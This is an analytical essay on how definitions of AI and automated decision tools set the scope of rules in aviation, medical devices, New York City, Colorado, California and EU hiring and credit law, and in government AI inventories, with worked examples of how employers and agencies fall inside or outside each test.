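ED-324 has already slipped from the June 2026 target given in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Its name has also varied. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a standard for products "Implementing AI", while the presentation from the same month and EUROCAE's current list refer to machine learning. The narrower title is more useful to a buyer, because a knowledge-based system with hand-written rules would count as AI under many definitions but has no training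 data for the standard to govern.

EASA's labels for levels of AI need similar care. In its 2020 roadmap, as Myklebust and colleagues present it, Level 3 meant AI operating autonomously. EASA now calls Level 3 "advanced automation", and the level includes operations with no human user present. An aviation brochure could use that phrase for a learned system with more autonomy than any other system on the aircraft.

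### Borrowing an old certificate

Suppose a press maker replaces a certified light curtain with the camera, still calls the feature "automatic hand protection", and supplies a SIL 3 certificate for the controller that runs the network. The certificate may be genuine. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 allows engineers to apply integrity levels to hardware that runs software of any class, including Class III. But the controller's level doesn't cover the whole safety function, which also includes the lens, the network and the brake. The buyer should ask whether the certificate covers the network, and which version of it.

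Under the 510(k) route, US law lets a medical device maker support its safety claim by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices, 96.2% of them cleared through this route. It also cites earlier research by Muehlematter and colleagues, which found that many such devices trace their chain of equivalents back to products without AI.

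An old program's approval doesn't automatically extend to a network. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), equivalence covers intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. But in this comparison, a test that was adequate for a program with fixed thresholds may leave out what matters most for a network, such as how it performs on scanners or patients missing from its training data.

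The FDA sometimes has to decide which rules apply to a new kind of software. In September 2026 it placed AI software that flags possible heart conditions in Class II, the moderate-risk class (Blankenship 2026, *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*). A novel device with no equivalent on the market falls into Class III by default, where makers normally need premarket approval backed by clinical evidence. Makers usually avoid this by filing a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to create a new category with its own rules. Later products can then claim equivalence to the first one in the category. Alshahrani finds that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants on the list created categories that makers later used for 181 clearances. Those makers could compare their products with something closer than a program from before machine learning.

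The FDA compiles its list much more loosely. According to its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page, staff identify devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of their authorisations or in their classification. The terms come from the FDA's own glossary, and the agency warns that the list is not comprehensive. Whether a device appears can therefore depend on the words its company chose for the summary.

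This affects what anyone can conclude from the list. Entries rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Much of that growth is surely real, but makers have probably also become more willing to write "AI" where they once wrote "algorithm". About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging systems, and the listing doesn't show whether their machine learning component reads the image or only removes noise. Australia's regulator searches product names and intended purposes instead of summaries, and also accepts declarations from suppliers. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) counted 125 entries in Australia and 1,357 in the US. It attributes part of the gap to how each regulator counts versions of a product, but cannot separate the effect of market size from the effect of how each list is built.

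The list is also a poor substitute for evidence about patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 listed devices to registered prospective trials, and only three had results on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. An entry shows that a device passed the FDA's review for its class and may be sold, but it adds no information about how well the learned part works. The same legal requirements apply whether or not a device is listed.

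Devices that use machine learning most need different treatment when they change after approval. The FDA traditionally reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Since 2022, US law has let makers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will assess them. Changes that follow the plan need no new submission. A hospital that relies on an accuracy study should ask whether the maker has since updated the model under such a plan.

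### Asking a fixed rule for evidence it does not need

A broad definition can easily lead to the opposite mistake. The Institution of Engineering and Technology adopts the UK government's description of AI as "Machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence". Workers once watched pressure gauges and closed valves by hand, so a cautious buyer could decide that the controller on the pressure vessel is AI.

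If the buyer sends its vendor EASA's questions about data, such as how representative the training set is, the vendor can't answer them because the controller has no training set. The vendor might create a test set just to have something to report, perhaps 10,000 readings with every answer correct. By the 3/*n* rule, the error rate could still be as high as 0.03%, whereas the five-hour test covers all 16.8 million combinations and leaves no error rate to estimate. The demand for AI evidence would cost money and leave the buyer with a weaker safety claim.

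Expert systems fall between the two. EASA's proposed Issue 03 extends its guidance to knowledge-based AI, and mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the paper, explains that the agency distinguishes this kind of AI from traditional software, which has every rule written into the code. A reasoning engine can chain rules into conclusions that none of their writers foresaw, which justifies extra checks on a base of several thousand rules, including whether the rules conflict and whether they cover every case. With only two rules, an engineer can list every possible conclusion on one page, so the ordinary methods for fixed-rule software are enough.

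## Deciding whether a tool shapes a decision about a person

Lawmakers concerned with hiring, credit and public benefits often classify software by whether it assists or replaces a person who makes decisions about other people, whereas safety engineers classify it by how thoroughly they can check it. Statutes call such decision software an AEDT, ADS or ADMT, and "automated decision tool" is a general name for all of them. This approach should avoid arguments about whether logistic regression is machine learning. But most office decisions now involve some software, so lawmakers add a threshold, such as requiring that the tool "substantially" assist or "materially" influence the decision. People then argue over whether the tool's role is substantial or material, and the organisation that uses the tool holds most of the evidence.

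### New York City's hiring law

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an automated employment decision tool is a computational process that meets four conditions:

1. it derives from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence";
2. it issues a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation;
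3. somebody uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making";
4. the decision is an employment decision that affects people.

An employer may not screen candidates with such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

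The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. The result is the impact ratio. In the city's example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's ratio is about 0.98. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the law doesn't require an employer to act on a poor ratio. Ordinary discrimination law still applies.

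The department enforces the law and also wrote the rule that interprets it. It published two drafts, took comments on both from employers, law firms, developers and advocacy groups, and adopted the final version in April 2023. Under that rule, a tool "substantially" assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of these things:

- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
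- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that came from other factors, including a person's judgment.

This is much narrower than the ordinary English meaning. A manager who reads a score for every applicant and treats it as the second most important factor would normally say the score helped substantially, but the rule does not cover that manager's tool. In the second round of consultation, Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the definition was too narrow.

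The rule also narrows the list of techniques by requiring that a computer at least partly choose the inputs or their weights to improve accuracy. A fitted regression like system B's meets this condition whatever people call it, but a points table that a manager wrote by hand does not, even if it rejects applicants without human review.

### When the recruiter also reads the résumés

System C, the neural network that ranks job applications, easily meets the technical part of the definition. Whether the law covers it depends on what the recruiter does with the ranking. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the recruiter can interview 20 of them.

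| What the recruiter does | Under the city's rule |
|---|---|
| Interviews the top 20 without reading any résumés | Covered, because nothing else counts |
| Reads only the 50 highest-ranked résumés | Probably covered, because the other 950 applicants lose on the ranking alone |
| Reads all 1,000, and counts the ranking as 40%, experience as 30% and education as 30% | Covered, because the ranking weighs most |
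| Reads all 1,000, and counts the ranking as 30%, experience as 35% and education as 35% | Not covered |
| Reads all 1,000, chooses 20, then swaps two of them after seeing the ranking | Covered, because the ranking overrules the recruiter |

The network is identical in every row. Employers are most likely to get the second row wrong, since a recruiter who reads 50 résumés carefully may feel that a person made the decision. According to the department's answers, an employment decision includes screening at any point in the process, as well as the final choice. The answers also exclude tools that search a résumé bank or invite people to apply, because someone who hasn't yet applied for a specific position is not a candidate.

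An employer can also change whether the law covers a tool by splitting or combining its criteria. Suppose it gives the tool's ranking 40% of the weight and "résumé review" 60%. The law does not apply, because the ranking is not the heaviest criterion. If the employer instead lists the review as experience, education and skills at 20% each, the ranking becomes the heaviest and the law applies. If the review score is the average of those three scores, every applicant gets the same total either way.

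Stated weights can also mislead when scores vary more on one criterion than on the others. In the fourth row, suppose the ranking gives scores from 0 to 100, while the recruiter gives nearly everyone between 70 and 80 for experience and for education. The ranking can then move an applicant's total by 30 points, but the other criteria can move it by only 3.5 points each. The ranking practically decides who gets an interview, even though it has the lowest official weight. A regulator could argue that "weighted" means weight in practice, but the rule is unclear on this.

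### Why a missing report proves nothing

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether employers obey the law. About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices about the use of a tool from 13 (3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. *Null Compliance* lists seven reasons why investigators might find nothing, and only some of them are breaches. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have sent its notices by email. It might never have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have seen its audit results and decided not to publish them. It might also have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the definition. "Null compliance" is the term for this situation, in which outsiders can't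 tell a breach from an exemption.

The figures are consistent with almost any rate of compliance. If only those 18 employers used covered tools, every employer that had to publish an audit did so, but if all 391 used them, 95% were in breach. The first possibility is hard to believe because surveys suggest that hiring software is common, although those surveys don't measure whether a score outweighs every other criterion. The law may also have reduced the number of tools in use, since Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using them.

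The reports that do exist are a poor sample too. Nearly all of them gave impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. The tools may be fair, but an employer that gets a bad result has good reasons to keep it private or to decide that the law never covered its tool. *Null Compliance* puts the highest possible fine for a year without publishing an audit at $547,500 ($1,500 a day) and points out that a discrimination case could cost much more. Job seekers can't correct for this, because one employer may publish an audit of a vendor's product while another employer using the same product doesn't.

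### What state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

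Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that these problems concerned audit quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. They were potential violations, and one company could account for several.

Timko and Schmidt explain that researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified the 32 companies as having published audits. Every company in the sample had therefore accepted that the law covered it. The comparison shows that the department checked paperwork badly, but it can't show how many employers wrongly decided they had no paperwork to publish.

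The department relied on complaints to find those employers, but Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the department received only two in the whole period. One reason is practical, since 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The definition is a deeper obstacle because an applicant cannot know how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

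Sources disagree about whether the department can investigate on its own initiative. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives it no such power. The Comptroller's staff concluded that it may act without a complaint but rarely does. They also found that the department seldom asked the city's technology office for help, although it admitted that it lacked technical expertise. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that the help it seldom sought included help deciding whether a tool met the definition.

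In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the department waits for complaints about something applicants can't see. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff listed.

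The city has since added resources more than it has changed its rules. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing city laws. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. Hoodline also describes a bill from May 2026 that would create a city AI office with its own complaint portal. The definition appears to be unchanged. The rule's official page, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, gives its effective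 date as 5 July 2023.

### Colorado trades duties for a wider definition

Colorado's legislature passed a much more ambitious law in 2024. It covered "high-risk artificial intelligence systems", meaning AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. An organisation had to answer two disputed questions: whether its software was AI and whether it was a substantial factor. Legislators postponed the start date to June 2026, then repealed the act in May 2026, before any of it took effect.

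The replacement is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies from 1 January 2027. It drops the word "AI" from the trigger. Automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, is technology that processes personal data and "uses computation to generate output" that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The main duties apply when ADMT "materially influences" a consequential decision, which requires that:

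- the output is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one;
- the output affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending.

Colorado's rule excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses, but its threshold is still far lower than New York City's. If a recruiter reads all 1,000 résumés and gives system C's ranking a weight of 30%, the New York rule doesn't cover that use, but the Colorado rule almost certainly does.

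| Subject | 2024 act, never in force | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and users of a system must take reasonable care | No separate duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk-management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessments | Required, and repeated each year | Not required |
| Notice that a tool is in use | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
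| After an unfavourable decision | The main reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal | A description of the decision and the tool's role within 30 days, a chance to correct data, and human review where "commercially reasonable" |

Businesses had wanted the change from the beginning. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the technology industry's fears that the 2024 act would lead companies to avoid Colorado. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* identifies the risk-management and impact-assessment duties as the main targets of criticism. Federal pressure came later. According to Holland & Knight (2026), President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out the act as excessive state regulation. A large AI developer challenged the act in federal court in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on the developer's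 side. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that a bipartisan committee recommended the new approach.

One objection to the 2026 act is that it doesn't require anyone to look for discrimination before it happens. Under the 2024 act, an employer using system C would have had to assess the risk of biased rankings in advance. The 2026 act instead requires the employer to tell rejected applicants what part the ranking played. An applicant who suspects bias must make a case about a network that only the employer and the vendor can test. The attorney general enforces the act, and individuals can't sue under it.

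Supporters of the new act have a partial answer. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that developers and users of these tools can both be liable under existing discrimination law, each in proportion to its fault. The act also voids contract terms that protect either side from paying for its own discrimination. This gives companies a financial reason to test their tools, though a legal duty to test would be stronger. The wider definition also covers programs that the 2024 act might have missed, such as fixed rules that reject loan applications.

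The new act still relies partly on the old vocabulary. It exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis, but only if they "do not use machine learning, foundation models, or large language models". A lender that scores applicants in a spreadsheet with fitted regression weights would again have to ask whether regression is machine learning.

It also exempts chatbots that give people information or make recommendations, provided that nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit such use. If a recruiter pastes résumés into a general chatbot and asks for the best five, the chatbot's developer has a good claim to the exemption, but the employer's claim is weak because the recruiter intended to use the chatbot for a hiring decision.

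Other states are choosing their own wording. Cunningham and Witt describe a Connecticut law, in force from October 2027, under which a tool's output must be a "substantial factor" that people use to "materially influence" a decision. A national employer may therefore have to classify the same tool separately in each place.

### California's test gets narrower with each draft

California's privacy agency regulates how private businesses use automated decision-making technology, a term it spent about two years defining. The agency's rules, which are part of the state's consumer privacy law, give people a notice, a right to information about the technology's logic and, with some exceptions, a right to opt out. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. A separate California law covers state agencies' own systems.

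| Version | What the technology had to do |
|---|---|
| Draft, December 2023 | Make or carry out a decision, or "facilitate" a human one |
| Formal proposal, November 2024 | Carry out a decision, replace a human one, or "substantially facilitate" one by being a key factor in it |
| Final rule, September 2025 | Replace human decision-making or "substantially replace" it |

In the final version, "substantially replace" means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The word "substantially" therefore mostly extends the rule to businesses that put a person at the end of the process for appearance's sake, not to tools that merely help a great deal.

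Suppose a recruiter reads every résumé and uses system C's ranking as the main factor. The 2023 draft covers this use easily, and the 2024 proposal covers it because the ranking is a key factor. The final rule excludes it if the recruiter understands the ranking and is free to ignore it. New York City's rule still covers it because the ranking counts more than any other factor.

Business groups had pressed for the narrower wording, reasonably arguing that "facilitate" could describe almost any office software, and Governor Gavin Newsom warned the agency in April 2025 against going too far. Unions and privacy groups objected that companies could exempt themselves by adding a reviewer. How easy that is depends on what counts as reviewing. A recruiter who gets through 1,000 résumés in two hours spends about seven seconds on each. The rule requires analysis but sets no minimum time, and the business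 itself initially judges whether its reviewers did enough.

### When a score counts as a decision in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR covers only decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Read literally, "solely" makes this the narrowest test, because a tool would fall outside it whenever a human made the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit-information agency.

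A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained the method only in outline and treated the rest as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank decided whether to lend.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if only the refusal counted. The bank would owe the woman an explanation it could not give, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, while SCHUFA, which did know, would owe her nothing under Article 22.

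Article 22 allows such scores if a contract requires them, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone relying on its wording should check for amendments.

The ruling gives more weight to what the decision-maker usually does than to its opportunity to do otherwise. A bank clerk who has full authority to depart from the score but almost never does could satisfy California's test for human involvement if the clerk really reviews each file. In the EU, that clerk's habits would be evidence that the bank draws strongly on the score. The Court didn't specify how often a decision-maker has to follow a score before the reliance counts as strong.

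### Measuring how much a score matters

The easiest evidence to collect is how often people agree with the tool, but it can be misleading. A recruiter and system C look at the same résumés, so they would often agree even if the recruiter never saw the ranking. An employer could find out how much the ranking affects recruiters' decisions by hiding it for half the applicants, chosen at random. In the invented figures below, recruiters read every résumé in both halves.

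| | Interviews for applicants in C's top fifth (100 people) | Interviews for everyone else (400 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking hidden | 40 | 40 |
| Ranking shown | 70 | 10 |

Recruiters who can see the ranking turn down 390 of the 400 lower-ranked applicants (97.5%), while those who can't see it turn down 360 (90%). The ranking therefore moves 30 of the 80 interviews from lower-ranked applicants to higher-ranked ones. The 97.5% rate alone would overstate how much recruiters rely on the ranking, because they would turn down most of these applicants without it.

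This result would probably settle the matter in Colorado, because the ranking clearly affects outcomes. In the EU it would help show strong reliance, although a court might ask whether a shift of 30 interviews in 80 is enough. In New York City it would matter only if the regulator looked past the employer's stated weights. In California it would barely matter, since a well-informed recruiter can be heavily influenced by the ranking and still count as involved. None of these laws requires an employer to run such an experiment, and an employer that wants to stay out of scope has little reason to.

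### System B under the four tests

The table applies the four tests to system B, the benefits agency's fraud score. It covers only the part of each law that concerns the tool's influence on the decision.

| Test | Inspectors automatically take the highest-scoring 1% | Inspectors read each file and treat the score as one factor among several |
|---|---|---|
| New York City: sole, heaviest or overruling factor | Met | Met only if the score outweighs every other factor or overrules the inspector |
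| Colorado: more than trivial, and affects the outcome | Met | Met if the score changes which files they choose |
| California: no human involvement | Met | Not met, if inspectors understand the score and can depart from it |
| EU, after SCHUFA: others draw strongly on the score | Met | Depends on how often the score settles the choice |

Most of these laws wouldn't apply to B anyway. New York City's law covers only employment, and California's privacy rules apply only to businesses. Colorado's act does cover public benefits, but it applies to persons "doing business" in the state, a phrase that doesn't fit a public agency well.

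Colorado's act also excludes activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention. The wording is ambiguous, and the exclusion may cover only controls that the law requires. If it is broader, the name an agency gives its score could affect whether the act applies. The French score, for example, mostly picks up mistakes rather than fraud. An agency that calls such a program a "fraud score" has an argument for exemption that it would lack if it called the same program an "overpayment score".

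Article 22 is the only one of the four that applies to the French score in practice. The committee minutes quoted in the French case suggest that practice for the top 1% of scores is close to the first column. For a household with a middling score, it may be closer to the second. The SCHUFA ruling is still an imperfect fit because it concerned one organisation that scored people and another that refused them, whereas the family-benefits offices both calculate the score and carry out the checks. The offices can argue that this leaves no gap in protection, because a household that loses money can challenge the office that took it away. La Quadrature du Net's side can reply that the household also has an interest in knowing why the office investigated it.

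That disagreement is about which decision to examine. An inspection follows the score, and an inspector who finds an overpayment relies on bank statements and interviews. If only the decision to reclaim the money counts, B has little influence on it and fails all four tests. If choosing whom to inspect also counts, B may be the main influence on that choice. New York City's drafters addressed this by defining an employment decision to include screening. Article 22 has no equivalent clause, so the Conseil d'État has to work out whether selecting a household for inspection is a decision, and whether an inspection affects the household significantly enough for the safeguards to apply.

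## Listing and buying AI in government

Regulators have to work out from outside how much an employer relies on a hiring tool, but a government buying software can refuse to sign until the supplier agrees to testing, and it can tell the public what it bought. To do this, it asks agencies what systems they use, decides which ones fall under the trigger term, adds safeguards to their contracts and publishes a list. If an official leaves a system out at the start, it usually gets no safeguards later, because the people who write the contracts and publish the list work from the agencies' answers.

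### California's empty list

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's inventory law, Assembly Bill 302, in October 2023. It covers software that uses AI, machine learning, statistics or data analysis to produce a simple result, such as a score, for consequential decisions about people. Agencies must report the systems they already use and those they have only proposed to use or buy. The law doesn't cover the courts, the legislature, the University of California, local governments or school districts.

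For the 2024 list, the California Department of Technology emailed 204 agencies, printed the definition on the form and sent weekly reminders. It received 198 replies (197, according to one passage of its report), and none listed a high-risk system. The six agencies that didn't reply included the Secretary of State and two state university campuses.

The department passed on these answers without checking them. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that it was up to agencies to interpret the law. He said that even when his department had a copy of a contract, it didn't know whether or how the agency used the product.

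The corrections department had left out COMPAS, its long-standing questionnaire for assessing prisoners. The employment department's answer was just as surprising, because in the last week of 2020 it paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after software from Thomson Reuters gave applicants fraud scores. A state analysis later found that about 600,000 of those claims, more than half, were legitimate. The department wouldn't tell CalMatters whether it still used the software, saying that the answer could help criminals. Yet the California Department of Technology's guidance for agencies, *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Data Collection*, gives a similar system, AI that recommends approving or denying benefits, as an example of what to report.

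Legislative staff had meanwhile estimated that a bill requiring agencies to assess such algorithms would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat couldn't fully explain the mismatch but suggested that agencies might be considering future systems that didn't meet the inventory law's definition. That may explain part of it, but the list should also have included any firm proposal to buy a high-risk system.

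### Six systems a year later

For 2025, the California Department of Technology surveyed 182 agencies and received 175 replies. Most of the drop from 204 in 2024 occurred because the state university's campuses, which had answered separately that year, now counted as one agency. The department excused the other seven agencies it surveyed. Four were part of another agency's answer, one no longer operates, one isn't a state agency, and the State Compensation Insurance Fund cited a statute that exempts it.

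Four agencies reported eight systems, and three of those agencies have the six that are in use.

| System in use | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Turns a 74-question interview into a rehabilitation plan |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Scores the likelihood of a felony arrest within three years of release |
| Parole Violation Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends a sanction for a parole violation, and whether to discharge someone from parole |
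| Proctorio | State university | Flags possible cheating in remote exams |
| Turnitin AI detector | State university | Estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a student's essay |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detector | Employment | Ranks unemployment claims as high, medium or low risk |

The Department of Cannabis Control also reported a system in development that uses an OpenAI model to check whether packaging might appeal to children. The state university reported a discontinued trial of a customised language model that screened job applications, much as system C does.

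The static risk score is technically the simplest of these tools, but it has some of the firmest consequences. Staff can calculate it by hand from facts such as age, gender and criminal record. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, developed it, so it probably counts as "statistical modeling" even when nobody uses a computer. A prisoner with the top score of 5 can't join the state's community re-entry programmes and gets stricter supervision on parole. Prisoners can challenge a manual score through the corrections department's own process, but the department says it cannot change an automated one, so they have to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

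When an agency reported a system, the Department of Technology met its staff and asked four further questions:

1. Are the automated decision features switched on or in use?
2. Does the system materially affect people in a legal or similarly significant way?
3. Which areas of life does it affect?
4. Does it produce a simple output for an immediate decision, or a more complex one that feeds a fuller review before anyone decides?

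The department says it derived these questions from the statute, but the fourth is narrower than the statutory text, which covers any simple output that "assists" a decision. A score can assist a decision that also involves a full review. COMPAS and the fraud detector both stayed on the list. If the fourth question had been decisive, COMPAS would probably have been removed, because staff must never use its score as the only factor. The fraud detector might have been removed too, since the employment department describes its output as one of many factors.

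Closer questioning, which according to CalMatters produced the longer list, can't be the whole explanation, because the department met only with agencies that had already reported something. Those meetings could confirm or remove an entry, but they couldn't prompt a report from an agency that had submitted none. The department did let agencies add systems after the deadline. CalMatters had also named two missing systems in May 2025, and both appear on the second list, so publicity may have mattered as much as the department's process. Neither agency has publicly explained why it changed its answer.

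Six agencies withdrew seven systems, and the Department of Technology agreed each time. Caltrans, the transport department, had a sound reason for withdrawing two tools, which inform general research on roads and make no findings about individuals. But it also argued that one of them doesn't "substantially assist" a decision, and California's law doesn't include the word "substantially". New York City's hiring law does, and the word excludes many tools there. The rehabilitation department withdrew a system called "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" because, it said, the system only compiles data, which the statute excludes. If so, the system does no analytics or modeling, despite its name.

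The published entries are uneven, but some are useful. The state university acknowledged that outside studies of AI detectors had found false accusations, especially against people writing in a second language, and a student facing a hearing could use that acknowledgment. The employment department's entry contains no error rate for its fraud detector and doesn't mention the claims it paused in 2020.

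### Federal lists of AI

US federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order in December 2020, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported on the first round of inventories, in which 20 of 23 agencies had submitted 1,241 uses. Five inventories were complete, and the other 15 had gaps or errors. Nine agencies had included a total of 277 research projects, which the instructions excluded. The State Department later removed 15 entries after deciding they weren't AI.

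GAO (2024) also found that two offices in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) disagreed about whether one tool was AI. The software, which DHS had listed as AI, gives reports of cyber threats a confidence score based partly on whether other sources support them. The department's technology office considered it AI because it met the broad 2018 statutory definition. In July 2023, staff at the agency that runs the software said it wasn't built as AI. They didn't know how to get it off the list, and it was still there in November.

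GAO sided with the staff and called the inventory inaccurate. It was right that DHS had no step for checking whether a listed system was AI, but its conclusion that the tool was not AI is weaker. The engineers described how they had built the software, while the technology office applied a legal definition that includes techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". GAO's own framework is broader still and treats tax-preparation software as an early form of AI, so it is hard to see why a scoring model would not count.

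The totals have since grown quickly, partly because the reporting rules changed. The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports a 105% rise from 1,757, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a 69% rise, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. The figures probably differ because agencies added entries after the 2024 list first appeared.

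NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the increase that Brookings measured, having gone from 18 uses to 425. Its spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that its actual use hadn't changed much, and that the new list included research projects it hadn't reported before. Without NASA, the government-wide rise is about 50%. NASA was also one of the nine agencies that GAO had faulted for listing research projects. The instructions exempt basic and applied research, but one exception is research meant to develop an application for the agency's own use. A space agency can interpret that exception as either including or excluding its research.

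### The label that brings duties

If a federal agency's use of an AI system is "high-impact", then besides listing the system, the agency must test it, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people an appeal, or else stop using it. In 2024, the equivalent label covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. The 2025 rules apply the label only when AI is the "principal basis" for the outcome.

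Suppose a federal agency uses system B, the fraud score, and inspectors read each file before visiting a household. The score significantly influences whom they visit, so the 2024 wording covers it. Under the 2025 wording, the agency could argue that the inspectors' reading of the file was the principal basis for the visit.

Brookings matched entries across the two years by agency and name, and found that 175 of 207 uses with the old label kept an equivalent one. The other 32, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, lost it. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that AI wasn't the principal basis. Eight uses without the old label gained the new one. Agencies put a further 110 uses in a new category for systems that the rules presume to be high-impact but the agency has decided are not.

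Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. Friedler thinks it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision process at all. That question would also bring in many trivial uses. Of the matched uses, 85% kept their label, which suggests that most agencies aren't exploiting the wording, but the matching covers only about 1,000 of the 3,611 entries.

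Labelling an AI use high-impact doesn't guarantee that the public can see the evidence about its risks. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the risk information that the budget office requires. The compliance deadline was 3 April 2026, and FedScoop reports that several agencies edited their inventories around then, with some adding detail and others removing the label.

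### AI inside ordinary products

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) treats AI in everyday software differently depending on whether an agency is listing it or buying it. For lists, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to include AI "embedded within other systems or applications" and to report a use when in doubt. OMB accepts that nobody could describe every instance, so an agency can report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, generating code, sorting email and unlocking a phone with face recognition. A high-impact use always needs its own entry. Some agencies publish the common uses separately from the individual entries, as EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) does.

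For purchases, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies Congress's exclusion for common commercial products that contain AI. A product has to pass both parts of a test to qualify for this exclusion:

- the public can readily buy it, and the supplier hasn't specialised or customised it for an agency;
- it has substantial purposes other than AI.

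A word processor that corrects spelling with AI is therefore on the list but outside the purchasing rules. OMB adds that the rules would probably cover a word processor that an agency uses mainly for its AI functions. That example depends on how people use the product, although the test is based on what the product is for. An office that used to type its own letters and now has the software write them could come under the rules without signing a new contract.

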